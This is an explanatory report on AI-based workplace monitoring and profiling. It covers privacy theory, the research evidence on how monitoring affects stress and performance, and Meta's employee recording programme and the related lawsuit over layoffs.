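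Refusing to take part may not protect a worker either. Barocas and Nissenbaum use the phrase "tyranny of the minority" for cases in which a few people's data lets a company draw conclusions about everyone else. Ballot Jones gives the workplace example of Readi, a product from the Canadian company Fatigue Science that predicts how tired a worker is from a work schedule, some demographic details and sometimes a sleep survey. The company developed it with data on more than five million periods of sleep from other shift workers' wearable devices. It tells customers that the software will "keep unions happy" because nobody has to wear anything, but a worker who would have refused the wearable still gets a fatigue prediction.

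Profiling may continue after an employee leaves the company. Participants in the Amellio study asked what would happen to their data after they left, and some wanted the right to have all of it erased. But employers often have to keep business records, and a former employee's emails may matter in a lawsuit years later. A sensible compromise is for the employer to keep the emails, delete the profile, and ban using the emails to rebuild it. The ban is necessary because the employer could compute much of the profile again from the emails.

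### A private chat and a productivity score

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, offered a way to judge such cases without relying on consent alone. Under her theory, *contextual integrity*, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it, not that it stays secret. For example, a patient expects a doctor to discuss the patient's symptoms with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer.

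Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by specifying five things: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the *transmission principle*, which is the condition under which the information flows. In a hypothetical case, Leila tells her colleague Tom in a private chat that her father is in hospital and asks him to take her three o'clock call. Their employer's software reads the message, records that Leila has handed off work and lowers her productivity score.

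| | The chat | The score |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Leila and her father | Leila |
| Sender | Leila | The employer's software |
| Recipient | Tom | Leila's manager |
| Type of information | A family emergency and a request for help | A measure of performance |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, by Leila's choice | Automatically, without her knowledge |

Almost everything has changed, so the new flow breaks the norms of the chat. Because some new flows are improvements, Nissenbaum's next step is to consider the interests of everyone affected, wider values such as fairness and freedom, and the purposes of the setting. The score fails on all three. The manager learns a little about Leila's workload, while Leila loses privacy and gets a lower score for responsibly arranging cover. The workplace may suffer too, because if people learn that asking for help lowers their score, they will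 stop asking, and some calls will go unanswered.

Other uses of the same chat system might be acceptable. If Leila had threatened Tom and he had reported it, an investigator would have a good reason to read the conversation. An assistant that offered to move Leila's call without telling anyone else why would also be easier to defend. All three uses would be permitted under a rule that the company owns the chat, and forbidden under a rule that private messages are always off limits.

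In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis (2025) doubts that the theory would protect people in court. His examples are mostly consumers and technology companies, but the argument applies at least as well to employment. Leila's lawyer would call the chat a confidence between colleagues, while the employer's lawyer would call it a work system, in a setting where managers have always assessed performance. Both descriptions are partly true, so a judge would have to weigh fairness, efficiency, security and other values with no fixed order of importance. Diamantis expects the side with more money and better lawyers to win most of these disputes.

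He also argues that norms can shift gradually. An employer might begin by counting messages, sort them by topic a year later and then score their tone. If no single step causes an outcry, workers may come to expect all of it, and the theory's initial presumption in favour of established norms would then protect the employer. Nissenbaum answers that the second stage can condemn an established practice too. That is true in principle, but it brings back the open-ended weighing of values that worries Diamantis.

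Diamantis says that contextual integrity may still be the best theory available. One repair he suggests is to give priority to one party's view of the setting, which for a private chat could be the view of the people writing in it. Employers and worker representatives could also write down the norms before the software is introduced, so that later changes would be visible.

### Listening and monitoring

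Benjamin Granger, chief workplace psychologist at the software vendor Qualtrics, makes a simpler distinction between "listening" and "monitoring". He told the trade publication Human Resources Director that listening is transparent, aggregated and free of punishment, while monitoring is often secret and has negative consequences. As an example of listening, he described a company that holds a quarterly webinar and tells employees that it will analyse the online chat for common themes.

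The distinction is useful, and the webinar easily meets all three conditions, but an employer can meet some without meeting the others. For example, it can openly announce that it scores individuals. It can also report only on groups but use the results to decide which office to close, which employees there might consider a penalty. Telling employees about the analysis also doesn't give them a way to refuse it.

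Aggregation can expose one person's score even when the employer means well. Suppose a team of five has an average morale score of 6 out of 10, and a second report shows that its four full-time members average 7. The five scores add up to 30 and the four to 28, so the only part-timer must have scored 2, even though neither report contains a name. Rounding both averages to whole numbers would reveal less, but the manager could still work out that the part-timer scored below 6.5.

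A minimum group size doesn't fully solve the problem. With a minimum of ten, a manager could still subtract a report on 11 people from one on 12 to learn about the twelfth. The software would also have to refuse reports on groups that differ by only a few members, including the same team before and after someone leaves. Some results identify people without any subtraction. A report that everyone in a team of ten is likely to resign identifies all ten, and a theme such as "the new meeting rooms are hard to enter in a wheelchair" may identify one person in a company of hundreds.

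Granger also advises employers who want to predict who will perform well or leave to combine behavioural data and metadata with surveys and written comments. Because these predictions are about individuals, an employer that follows this advice will need records on each person, even if it publishes only averages. Aggregation then protects workers only if nobody opens those records. Replacing names with codes doesn't change this. Barocas and Nissenbaum point out that a company can treat someone differently without knowing their name, as long as it can recognise them from one occasion to the next.

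### What design can and cannot fix

Critics, researchers and workers have suggested ways to limit the damage. Each of the five below addresses a real problem but leaves another unresolved.

| Remedy | What it improves | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Processing on the worker's own device | Raw messages need not reach the employer | The employer may still receive the conclusions |
| Access and correction | Workers can find and challenge mistakes | A correct inference can be just as harmful |
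| Short retention | Old behaviour drops out of the profile | The employer can act on a conclusion before deleting it |
| A separate custodian | Managers can't browse the profiles | The custodian can, and may answer to the same employer |
| A ban on use in discipline | Workers have less to fear from a bad score | Scores can still affect promotions and assignments |

Local processing works best when the profile serves only the worker, as in a writing assistant. It is less reassuring on a company laptop. One participant in the Amellio study pointed out that her employer could see her open the app even if its data were encrypted. Local processing also doesn't stop other software on the machine from sending data to outside companies.

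Access is most useful when workers can also see who has looked at their profile. One participant proposed a weekly summary of everything the system had sent to other people. But a profile also draws on colleagues' messages, so an employee who asks for the evidence behind a statement may see someone else's private remarks. Correcting a profile can also require employees to disclose private information. For example, an employee wrongly described as "probably pregnant" may have to reveal a bad back to get the description deleted.

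Short retention makes monitoring less useful for security, because someone who steals a few files a week is easier to catch with a year of records than with a month's. The employer could keep file-transfer logs for a year and delete message analysis after a few days, but only if the two are kept separate. Christl recommends completely separate systems for separate purposes in many cases, partly because data moved out of a system loses that system's safeguards.

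A custodian could be a works council, an outside body or a department with no power over pay and promotion. Participants in Chowdhary and colleagues' study trusted outside oversight more than a company's promise to supervise itself. But a separate custodian is less convenient. Christl notes that Microsoft's documentation describes a single role with access to all insider-risk functions as the "easiest way to quickly get started".

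A ban on using profiles for discipline needs an exception for serious offences such as theft, or the employer would have to ignore what its security software found. The ban is also hard to enforce by itself, because a manager who has read that an employee is "disengaged" can give the next big project to someone else and never mention the score. It is much stronger when a custodian holds the profiles and releases one only for a listed offence, since the manager then has no score to act on.

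## What monitoring does to trust, stress and performance

On average, workers whose employers monitor them electronically are slightly more stressed than other workers and no more productive. Most of the evidence comes from tracking activity in call centres and short laboratory tasks, so it is weak evidence about the effects of profiles built from messages. The effects also vary widely. For example, monitoring software reduced theft and raised sales at several hundred American restaurants, while students who believed an AI was watching them came up with fewer ideas than students who believed a person was.

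### The average effect

A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many studies of the same question. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combined 73 samples totalling 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples. The two teams searched much the same literature and probably used many of the same studies, so their results are not independent.

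The table shows the correlation between monitoring and each outcome. The brackets give the 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true values that would fit the data.

| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |
| Performance | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |
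| Sense of privacy invasion | 0.34 (0.04 to 0.64) | – |
| Rule-breaking and similar behaviour | – | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) |

These effects are mostly small. Suppose an employer monitors half of a large workforce, and stress scores follow a bell curve. With a correlation of 0.11, a randomly chosen monitored worker would be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. With a correlation of 0.19, it would be about 61%. Siegel and colleagues argue that even a small effect could matter for people who are monitored for many years. This is plausible, but few of the studies lasted long enough to test it.

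The performance result weakens one of the main reasons employers give for monitoring, which is higher output. The paper by Ravid and colleagues is an early version, and it reports a small gain (0.11) on one narrower measure, how well people carry out their assigned tasks. But in the final version, Ravid and colleagues did not conclude that monitoring improves performance.

The average may hide better results from well-designed systems, but the evidence is mixed. Ravid and colleagues found that task performance was slightly better when employers monitored to assess work or prevent losses (0.08), better still when the purpose was safety or administration (0.20), and no better when employers gave no reason. Siegel and colleagues found no such pattern, so it would be unwise to rely on it.

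Neither team calculated an average effect on trust in the employer. The closest outcomes are perceived fairness (−0.04) and commitment to the organisation (−0.10), both from Ravid and colleagues, and both confidence intervals include zero.

### Why surveys don't show cause

Siegel and colleagues also analysed laboratory and workplace studies separately. Monitoring had no measurable effect on stress in the laboratory (0.00), while the correlation between monitoring and stress in workplaces was 0.16.

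One likely reason is that laboratory tasks are too trivial to cause much stress. In one study, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, and nobody's pay or job depended on the result. But laboratory researchers usually decide who works under monitoring, while most workplace researchers compare people whose employers have already decided. The evidence on stress therefore comes mainly from workplace studies, which are poor at showing what caused it.

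In a hypothetical survey of 2,000 people, monitoring has no effect on mental health. Poor mental health affects 40% of call-centre workers and 20% of office workers, whether or not their employers monitor them, but call centres monitor more of their staff than offices do.

| | Monitored workers | Of these, in poor mental health | Unmonitored workers | Of these, in poor mental health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
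| Call centre | 800 | 320 (40%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| Office | 200 | 40 (20%) | 800 | 160 (20%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 360 (36%) | 1,000 | 240 (24%) |

The survey would show poor mental health among 36% of monitored workers and 24% of the others. The whole difference comes from the kind of job, but a journalist could easily blame the monitoring. Researchers could find the mistake in this example by comparing call-centre workers only with each other. They can't make that kind of comparison for differences they never measured, such as having a bullying manager who also likes monitoring software.

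Causation can also run the other way. A manager might start monitoring someone whose output has fallen because of depression. Many surveys also ask workers how closely their employers watch them, so an anxious employee might report more monitoring than a relaxed colleague who is watched just as closely.

Monitoring may still be harmful, but a survey can't show how much of the difference would disappear if the employer switched off the software.

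### What surveys of workers can show

Surveys are better evidence of what workers experience and want. California Labor Lab's *The impacts of electronic monitoring on worker mental health* treats the harm to mental health as established. But it cites a national survey, Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (2024), as evidence that a majority of US workers support legislation to regulate electronic monitoring, which a survey can show directly.

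ADP Research (2025), part of a payroll company, found that remote workers did not seem to feel more watched than on-site colleagues. Bringing people back to the office is therefore unlikely to stop them feeling watched, even though demand for keystroke and screenshot software rose when people started working from home.

*Monitoring what and how* (Jeske and Santuzzi, 2015) surveyed 190 students with jobs. Those who were closely monitored, through cameras, tracking of data entry, or recordings of chats and phone calls, tended to report lower job satisfaction and less emotional attachment to their employer. The study is one of the few to include message content, but it groups chat recording with cameras, so it can't show how much chat recording mattered. Students may also care less than career employees about a job they expect to leave.

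Trust can affect how staff react to a system, and the system can also affect their trust. *AI-enabled HRM systems in business organizations*, a 2026 study of AI in personnel management, found that the benefits of these systems were greater among employees who trusted them and smaller among those worried about privacy. Even very worried employees reported some benefit. These findings may mean that employers should earn trust before installing the software. However, people who already like their employer may rate everything it does more highly, and the survey can't rule out that explanation.

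In 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour, published a working paper on AI and mental strain at work. According to HRD's *AI adoption raises psychosocial risks at work, ILO warns*, the paper lists intrusive surveillance, excessive data collection, and loss of autonomy and dignity among the emerging risks, and also warns of mental overload and more intense work. The list is a sensible guide to what employers should check for, but it doesn't estimate how many workers have been harmed. Altiorem's *AI-driven intrusive surveillance and loss of autonomy at work* notes that the ILO also found AI can improve productivity and efficiency.

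### When people think an AI is watching

Experiments test for cause and effect by randomly assigning people to conditions. Schlund and Zitek (2024) used this method in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* to test whether people react differently to an AI observer than to a human one.

In one experiment, 157 students met on Zoom and worked in groups to invent themes for an amusement park. Some groups heard that a research assistant would monitor and evaluate them, and others heard that an AI would. After three minutes, every group got the same message that it wasn't producing enough ideas. Each student then had five minutes alone to list attractions for the park.

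Students in the AI condition listed 6.1 ideas on average, 27% fewer than the 8.4 in the human condition. When the researchers asked for feedback on the study, 31% of the AI group criticised the monitoring, compared with 7% of the other group.

The comparison was slightly unfair because the research assistant joined the video call and spoke, while the AI's message arrived in writing. Schlund and Zitek therefore repeated the experiment with 117 people, using written messages for everyone and keeping both observers in the call throughout. The AI group again listed fewer ideas (6.2 compared with 7.7) and also felt less autonomous (3.9 compared with 4.6 on a seven-point scale).

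The researchers used a Zoom account called "AI Technology Feed" in place of a real AI. The results are therefore about how people react when they believe an AI is judging them, and people might respond better to a real system that made useful comments. The experiments also had no group without monitoring, so they don't show whether a human observer helped or hurt. The participants were mostly students, and they had no job to lose.

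In a third experiment, 107 adults recalled being monitored by an AI and by a person. They remembered having less autonomy under the AI and a stronger wish to resist. These were real experiences, but participants chose their own examples, and their worst experiences with AI may have been the easiest to remember.

### Rule-breaking

Monitoring may make employees more likely to break rules, though employers often use it to prevent this. Fortune (2022) describes two studies by Thiel and colleagues, who wrote about them in *Harvard Business Review*. In the first, of about 100 employees, those who were monitored were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks and disregard instructions. By itself, this result is weak evidence that monitoring causes rule-breaking, because an employer with an unruly workforce has more reason to install monitoring.

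The second study, an experiment with 200 US employees, is better evidence. Monitored participants were more likely to act against their own moral standards. Thiel and colleagues suggest that monitored people unconsciously shift responsibility for their conduct onto whoever is watching. A worker may come to feel that catching problems is the system's job.

Siegel and colleagues found a small average effect of 0.09 across 11 samples with 2,815 people. All the studies relied on what workers reported about themselves or each other, and only one took place in a laboratory. Monitoring could also make people more aware of their own rule-breaking, so they would report more of it without behaving any differently.

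### Restaurants where monitoring worked

The best evidence for monitoring comes from *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013), a study of 392 American restaurants that installed Restaurant Guard, software that looks for signs of theft in sales records. For instance, a waiter might pocket a customer's cash and then cancel the sale. Each week, the software sent managers a list of cases too blatant for the waiter to explain away.

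The restaurants got the software at different times. The order depended largely on where the vendor's installation team was travelling, not on which restaurants had the most theft. The researchers could therefore compare changes at restaurants that had just installed it with changes over the same weeks at those still waiting. This comparison removes the effects of holidays, the weather and the economy, so long as they affected both groups equally.

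Detected theft fell by 22%, or $24 a week per restaurant. Revenue rose by $2,975 a week, or about 7%, and tips rose by 0.3 percentage points from 14.8% of the bill. Most of the improvement came from existing staff changing their behaviour. Waiters with a record of theft were also more likely to leave, apparently by choice, while their colleagues worked about two more hours a week.

The rise in revenue was more than 120 times the fall in detected theft. One possible explanation is that the software stopped a lot of theft that it could not detect. Another is that waiters who could no longer steal made up the money by selling more and giving better service, since they lived largely on tips. In the version published in 2015, Pierce and colleagues also considered whether staff found the new system fairer or felt that managers were watching everything more closely.

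The study is strong evidence that monitoring can change workplace behaviour, but the gains may not carry over to an office. An accountant on a fixed salary can't make up for lost income from theft by earning more tips. The study's data are also limited because they come from tills, which record sales and tips but not stress or trust.

Restaurant Guard is also far less intrusive than a behavioural profile. It searched transactions for a few known tricks and did not need to read waiters' messages or estimate their mood. In Washington University in St. Louis' *IT monitoring effective in deterring restaurant fraud*, Pierce describes it as less intrusive than cameras and constant watching by managers. The study gives employers a good argument for checking transactions, but a poor one for scoring chat messages.

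Other workplace studies have found benefits. Bhave (2014), in *The Invisible Eye?*, linked more frequent monitoring to better task performance, partly using data from two call centres. Siegel and colleagues cite an experiment in which airline captains saved fuel, especially when they had a target. Fuel, like restaurant sales, is easy to measure and close to what the employer wants. But in work such as legal advice or software design, staff may improve whatever the software counts and neglect the rest.

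### Why monitoring might cause harm

*Loss of autonomy* is the explanation with the most evidence. In Ravid and colleagues' analysis, more invasive monitoring was associated with a weaker sense of autonomy (−0.22, from five samples). Schlund and Zitek found that lower autonomy could statistically account for the extra criticism of the AI observer. It could not account for the drop in the number of ideas, because students who felt less autonomous did not list fewer. The researchers caution that such an analysis can't establish whether the loss of autonomy or the resistance came first.

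The evidence on *unfairness* is mixed. Monitoring itself had almost no relationship with perceived fairness, but invasive monitoring was associated with lower perceived fairness (−0.16). Workers seem to object more to how they are monitored than to being monitored at all. Thiel and colleagues also found that fair treatment made monitored people less likely to lose their sense of responsibility. According to Advisory Board (2022), they varied, among other things, how respectfully the administrator treated participants. Respectful treatment is easy for an employer to provide, but it does not correct inaccurate scores.

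A related complaint is that software takes behaviour out of context. Van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025), in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, argue that this is a neglected reason why workers resist algorithmic surveillance. They surveyed 435 European online workers three times. Repeated surveys help to establish the order of events, but they can't rule out other causes the way an experiment can. These workers do small paid tasks for clients online, whereas many office staff have closer contact with their managers and more chances to explain themselves. Even so, employees who tested ASPECT had a similar problem when it took their sarcasm literally.

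*Self-censorship* matters most when software reads messages, but the evidence for it is the weakest. An employee might stop joking with colleagues, avoid admitting a mistake in writing, or move a sensitive conversation to the phone. The students who listed fewer ideas may have been holding back ideas that an AI might misjudge. They may also have been annoyed, distracted or deliberately unhelpful. Schlund and Zitek treat the lower output as a form of resistance, but they didn't ask the students whether they had withheld ideas.

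If self-censorship is common, it would make profiles less accurate as well as harm the workplace. Software that scores morale from chat would overestimate it once employees had learned not to complain there. Researchers could look for this by checking whether, after monitoring is announced, complaints and questions become rarer in monitored channels and phone calls become more frequent.

### Notice, control and coaching

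Ravid and colleagues also compared different kinds of monitoring. The table shows how three features relate to workers' attitudes, a combined measure that includes fairness, satisfaction and commitment.

| Feature of the monitoring | Correlation with attitudes | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Workers know more about it | 0.24 | 13 |
| Workers have more control over how and when it happens | 0.24 | 10 |
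| It is more invasive | −0.17 | 17 |

These correlations are larger than most of those for monitoring itself, so how an employer monitors may matter more for attitudes than whether it monitors at all. More invasive monitoring also correlated with worse performance (−0.22), though this result comes from only six samples.

The evidence for advance notice has an important gap, because only two samples measured whether better information reduced stress, too few to calculate an average. Workers may think well of an employer that explains everything and still find the monitoring stressful. Notice of a continually updated profile also can't be as complete as notice of a keystroke counter.

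The second row covers workers' control over the methods and timing of monitoring, such as being able to pause it, which is not quite the same as having a say in the design. Workers with more control found monitoring fairer (0.26) and less invasive of their privacy (−0.15). A pause button is easy to add to screen recording but much harder to add to a profile that draws on email, because the messages stay in the archive after the pause ends.

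People seem to object less to monitoring when it is used for coaching than for assessment. In Schlund and Zitek's largest experiment, 814 adults imagined selling products by phone while either an AI or a person analysed some of their calls. Half read that the purpose was to evaluate them, and half that it was to give them feedback for their development. They then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to quit.

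| | AI analyses the calls | A person analyses the calls |
|---|---|---|
| To evaluate performance | 5.20 | 4.92 |
| To help the worker develop | 4.34 | 4.55 |

When AI did the monitoring, changing its purpose from evaluation to coaching lowered the intention to quit by 0.86 points. When the purpose was evaluation, replacing the AI with a person lowered it by only 0.28 points, a difference that could be due to chance. These results suggest that an employer worried about resignations has more reason to consider how it uses the analysis than who carries it out. However, the jobs in the study were not real, so participants could only report whether they would intend to quit.

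The participants also had no reason to doubt the stated purpose. Real employees might, especially if they have heard about the Barclays desk sensors, which reportedly ended up tracking individuals. Employees have little reason to trust a promise that monitoring is for coaching if a manager can open the same records before a round of layoffs.

It is also unclear whether coaching reduces stress. None of the samples that Ravid and colleagues used to study stress involved monitoring for development. Siegel and colleagues found much more stress where the monitoring system gave workers feedback (0.27) than where it did not (−0.02), but all 11 samples without feedback came from laboratories, compared with only one of the four with feedback. Monitoring is linked to more stress in real workplaces than in laboratories, so the difference may have little to do with feedback. Feedback is also not necessarily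 coaching, since it may be only a weekly count of completed calls rather than useful advice.

### From activity tracking to rolling profiles

None of these studies compares workers who have a rolling profile with workers who don't. Most are about monitoring activity, such as typing speed, completed calls or sales. Siegel and colleagues note that most of the research took place in call centres or laboratories, and half of the studies they reviewed date from 2009 or earlier, long before language models could summarise a person's messages. Ravid and colleagues found few studies of technology that targets thoughts and feelings, although they consider it among the most invasive kinds of monitoring.

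A few studies come closer to AI profiling. Jeske and Santuzzi included recorded chats, and the students in Schlund and Zitek's study believed that an AI was following their conversation and written answers. But the supposed AI monitored only a short task and made one complaint. It had no baseline for any student and drew no conclusions about their character or plans.

Recent research often groups these technologies together, which makes the gap harder to see. Eurofound's *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue*, a 2026 literature review, covers both AI that learns from data and simple software that follows fixed rules. That scope is reasonable for a review of how software manages people, but an employer can't use a finding about automatic shift schedules to predict what will happen if it starts scoring email.

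Some of these findings probably apply to AI profiling. Workers have little control over rolling profiles, and in the analysis by Ravid and colleagues, monitoring that gave workers less control was associated with worse attitudes. Profiles also draw on many kinds of activity, and broader monitoring was associated with a weaker sense of autonomy, though only three samples measured this. The preference for coaching over evaluation should also apply, since it depends on what the employer does with the results. The restaurant gains are much less likely to carry over, because the software there looked for specific acts, such as cancelling sales, that waiters knew were wrong and could stop. An employee profiled as "disengaged" may have no idea what to change.

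The size of the effect on stress is hard to predict. A profile could be more stressful than a keystroke counter, because any message might count and nobody knows how. It could also be less stressful, because it runs in the background without targets or an on-screen score. An employer could find out by introducing profiling first in randomly chosen offices, using only activity tracking in some of the others, and measuring stress, performance and resignations in all of them.

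Whoever ran such a trial would have to tell staff what it was testing, because workers can't be stressed by a profile they don't know exists. If an employer profiled people in secret, a stress survey might show good results until the workers found out.

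## How workers and employers have responded

Meta's employees learned in April 2026 that the company would record how they used their work computers. Many protested, and two months later Meta suspended the programme. In July, 26 people whom Meta had selected for layoffs sued the company, alleging that AI systems had scored them and helped to choose them. The two disputes involve similar kinds of data but are separate. Meta announced the recording programme and said it was for training AI, but it denies that AI chose anyone for the layoffs.

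Cases like these show what can happen once staff know about a programme, including what managers concede and how quickly, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens. Journalists hear about programmes that leak or provoke a petition, and seldom about those that staff accept or never discover. Meta is also unusual because many of its staff build software and could work out for themselves what a keystroke log would contain.

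### Recording work to train AI

Meta created the Model Capability Initiative (MCI) to teach AI models how people operate computers. The models were good at research and coding but still poor at tasks such as using drop-down menus and keyboard shortcuts, according to an internal announcement quoted in Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta started the programme in its AI unit and announced it to employees in April.

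The software ran on the laptops of Meta's staff in the United States. RTÉ reports that it captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and periodic screenshots across hundreds of websites, including Google, LinkedIn, GitHub and Slack. Employees could not opt out. They worried that the software would collect passwords, credit card details, immigration documents and health information. Some also feared that they were training their own replacements, and Meta announced 8,000 job cuts in the same week that the press reported on the tool.

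Meta defended the tracking by saying that AI agents need "real examples of how people actually use" computers and that the data was "not used for any other purpose" (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). The first argument is reasonable, because a written guide to a program won't contain the wrong clicks people make or how they recover from them. Meta would also have lost some data if it had allowed people to opt out, and perhaps the most varied data, if those who handle unusual or confidential work were the most likely to do so. But a model learning to use menus doesn't need examples from any particular person, so Meta could have started with volunteers.

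AI companies also pay people for examples of work. According to RTÉ, OpenAI has reportedly asked contractors, through Handshake AI, to upload real documents, spreadsheets and code from their past and current jobs. Scale AI, in which Meta bought a 49% stake in June 2025, has more than 700,000 contributors with advanced degrees on its Outlier platform. It pays clinicians up to $120 an hour to write diagnostic questions and rank AI models' answers.

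A contractor can turn down a task much more easily than an employee can refuse software on a work laptop. But even a paid contractor may have no right to share a spreadsheet from an old job, and the customers listed in it have not consented. Meta could not have bought what it wanted from Outlier, because written answers from experts are a poor substitute for recordings of mouse movements.

### The petition and the 30-minute pause

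Several Meta employees called the programme "dystopian" in internal messages, and a petition demanded that the company scrap it. The petition had more than 1,500 signatures by early June and later passed 1,800. That is a little over 2% of Meta's workforce, which was roughly 80,000 people, as implied by the 8,000 job cuts that made up about 10% of it. But the software recorded only US staff, so the share among the people affected was higher. Some opponents may also not have wanted to sign their names during a round of layoffs.

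In June, after weeks of protest, Meta told staff in a memo seen by the BBC that they could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption. An employee would have needed 16 pauses to avoid recording for a full eight-hour day. Pausing works well for a private task that the employee can see coming, such as filling in a visa form, but much less well when a colleague unexpectedly sends a message about a cancer diagnosis, because the message may be on the screen before the employee can react.

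Employees who ask for an exemption have to tell the company that they object, and may have to explain why. Participants in the Amellio study, who discussed an invented wellbeing app, worried about this kind of conversation. Opponents of Meta's programme rejected the new options as inadequate and demanded that the programme end "entirely, immediately, forever".

### The exposed data

Meta halted the programme on 22 June. A Meta engineer had discovered that people across the company could open data collected through MCI, Business Standard reports. According to Stan (2026), in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*, which draws on documents reviewed by Reuters, the exposed material included private conversations, performance data and transcriptions. Neither report gives a figure for how many staff, if any, read it.

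Meta could have kept its promise to use the files only for training and still have left private conversations open to its whole workforce. To prevent that, it needed tight access controls or less sensitive data. It could, for example, have recorded volunteers working in test accounts with invented messages. The examples would have been less natural, but a leak would have done little harm.

Meta described the programme as suspended, not cancelled, and indicated that taking part would be optional if it returned. In mid-September, Business Standard cited a Business Insider report that the programme was still suspended. Meta has not explained how it used the data or whether it trained a model on any of it. This matters to the people recorded because ending the collection does not remove what a model has already learned.

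The order of events suggests that the petition helped win concessions but did not stop MCI by itself. Meta introduced the pause and the exemptions after weeks of protest, then suspended MCI after the exposed data was discovered. Without that discovery, Meta might well have kept MCI running with the 30-minute pause.

### What the laid-off workers allege

The 26 plaintiffs filed their suit anonymously in a federal court in California on 13 July 2026. All had taken protected leave and had requested or received an adjustment for a disability, according to *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026). Eight women had taken maternity or pregnancy-related leave, four men had taken parental leave, and one woman had cared for a relative. Another man alleged that a manager had warned him he would be selected for the layoffs if he took medical leave.

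The complaint alleges that Meta did not rely on "the considered judgment of managers who knew the work", as Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026) quotes it. Instead, the plaintiffs say, Meta used a group of AI-assisted systems to score, rank and select people. Sellers (2026), in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*, lists the systems named in the complaint:

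- Metamate, an internal assistant based on a large language model.
- "Second brain" agents, trained on employees' own messages and documents.
- A productivity score computed from keystrokes, mouse activity, screen content, browser history, messages and email.
- Dashboards that counted how many AI tokens each employee used, as a measure of how far they had adopted AI.
- AI-assisted tools for performance reviews.

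If the allegation is true, the productivity score would be a behavioural profile, and Meta would have used it for one of the most serious decisions an employer makes. The use of the "second brain" agents would be a striking case of function creep, because employees had trained the agents themselves.

The alleged score and MCI both involve keystrokes and screen content, but no court has found that MCI data played any part in the layoffs. MCI is also unlikely to have been the score's main source. Meta announced it in April and cut off the laid-off workers' access on 20 May, so the software would have collected only a few weeks of data on most staff. A score that covered earlier months must have used other records.

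### How leave could lower a score

The plaintiffs claim that Meta kept the systems running while they were on leave, which lowered their scores. According to the law firm Holland & Hart, one plaintiff says her AI-adoption score dropped because the system counted her leave as inactivity instead of excluding it from the measurement period.

Suppose an employer counts how often two engineers use an AI assistant over 26 weeks. Priya works all 26 weeks and uses it 50 times a week, for a total of 1,300. Dana takes 12 weeks of parental leave and uses it 60 times a week for the other 14, for a total of 840. Dana's total is 35% lower than Priya's, even though she used the assistant 20% more per week worked.

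An employer could fix this by dividing by the weeks each person worked. But that wouldn't help people whose disability slows them down all year, whom the complaint also covers. It might also treat Dana unfairly in her first weeks back, when she has old messages to read and no projects under way. If the software instead used a rolling 14-day profile, the window would contain no work on the day Dana returned, and the software would have to either wait for new data or compare her with a baseline from months earlier.

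Neither this arithmetic nor the number of plaintiffs proves that Meta made the mistake. If 5% (an invented figure) of the workforce had recently taken protected leave, a layoff of 8,000 people that ignored leave would include, on average, about 400 people who had taken it. To show that leave counted against people, the plaintiffs would need to compare the layoff rate among those who took it with the rate among similar colleagues who didn't.

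### Meta's reply

Meta answered with a declaration from Linh Doan, a director in human resources. The table compares her account and the company's other statements with the complaint.

| | The plaintiffs allege | Meta says |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose | AI-assisted systems scored, ranked and selected people | Human business leaders made every selection |
| Criteria | Productivity, use of AI, and reviews based partly on use of AI | Job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, job function, specialised skills and an efficient reporting structure |
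| Leave and disability | Scores fell because the systems ignored protected leave | Meta selected no plaintiff because of leave or disability |
| Use of AI tools | It affected both reviews and layoffs | It was not a basis for either |

The two accounts conflict less on the first row than they seem to, because a manager can make the final choice and still rely on a number that software produced. That could have happened through the past performance ratings on Meta's list. If managers based the ratings on their own knowledge of people's work, Meta's account is a strong defence. If the ratings included an activity or AI-use score, as the plaintiffs allege, then a person who sorted employees by rating would have passed on any error in that score.

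### The rulings

On 17 July, Judge William Orrick refused to issue an emergency order to stop the layoffs, which took effect from 22 July. He found that the plaintiffs had raised "serious questions going to the merits", which means that their claims deserve a proper examination. They had not met the higher standard of showing that they would probably win. The sworn accounts conflicted, and nobody had yet tested Meta's evidence.

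An emergency order also requires harm that money can't repair later. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that a person can't redo the birth of a child or a course of medical treatment. Meta's lawyer replied that the workers were losing only subsidised health insurance, not all access to cover, and could recover the cost if they won, according to Carrier Management (2026). Orrick largely agreed with Meta, finding that damages or back pay could make up for lost insurance, leave and shares.

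He was more concerned about four plaintiffs on work visas sponsored by Meta, who would have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country. "Loss of immigration is different," he wrote, as quoted in Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*. He ordered Meta to explain how and why it had selected those four, and said he might reconsider if new evidence emerged about how the company had used AI.

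At a hearing on 24 August, Judge Orrick said the Meta workers suing over their layoffs were unlikely to get a longer-lasting order to preserve their jobs and benefits, because the evidence so far did not persuade him that they would probably win. He said their claims were probably better suited to private arbitration, where they could ask for an independent audit of the layoff decisions (Miller, 2026, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*).

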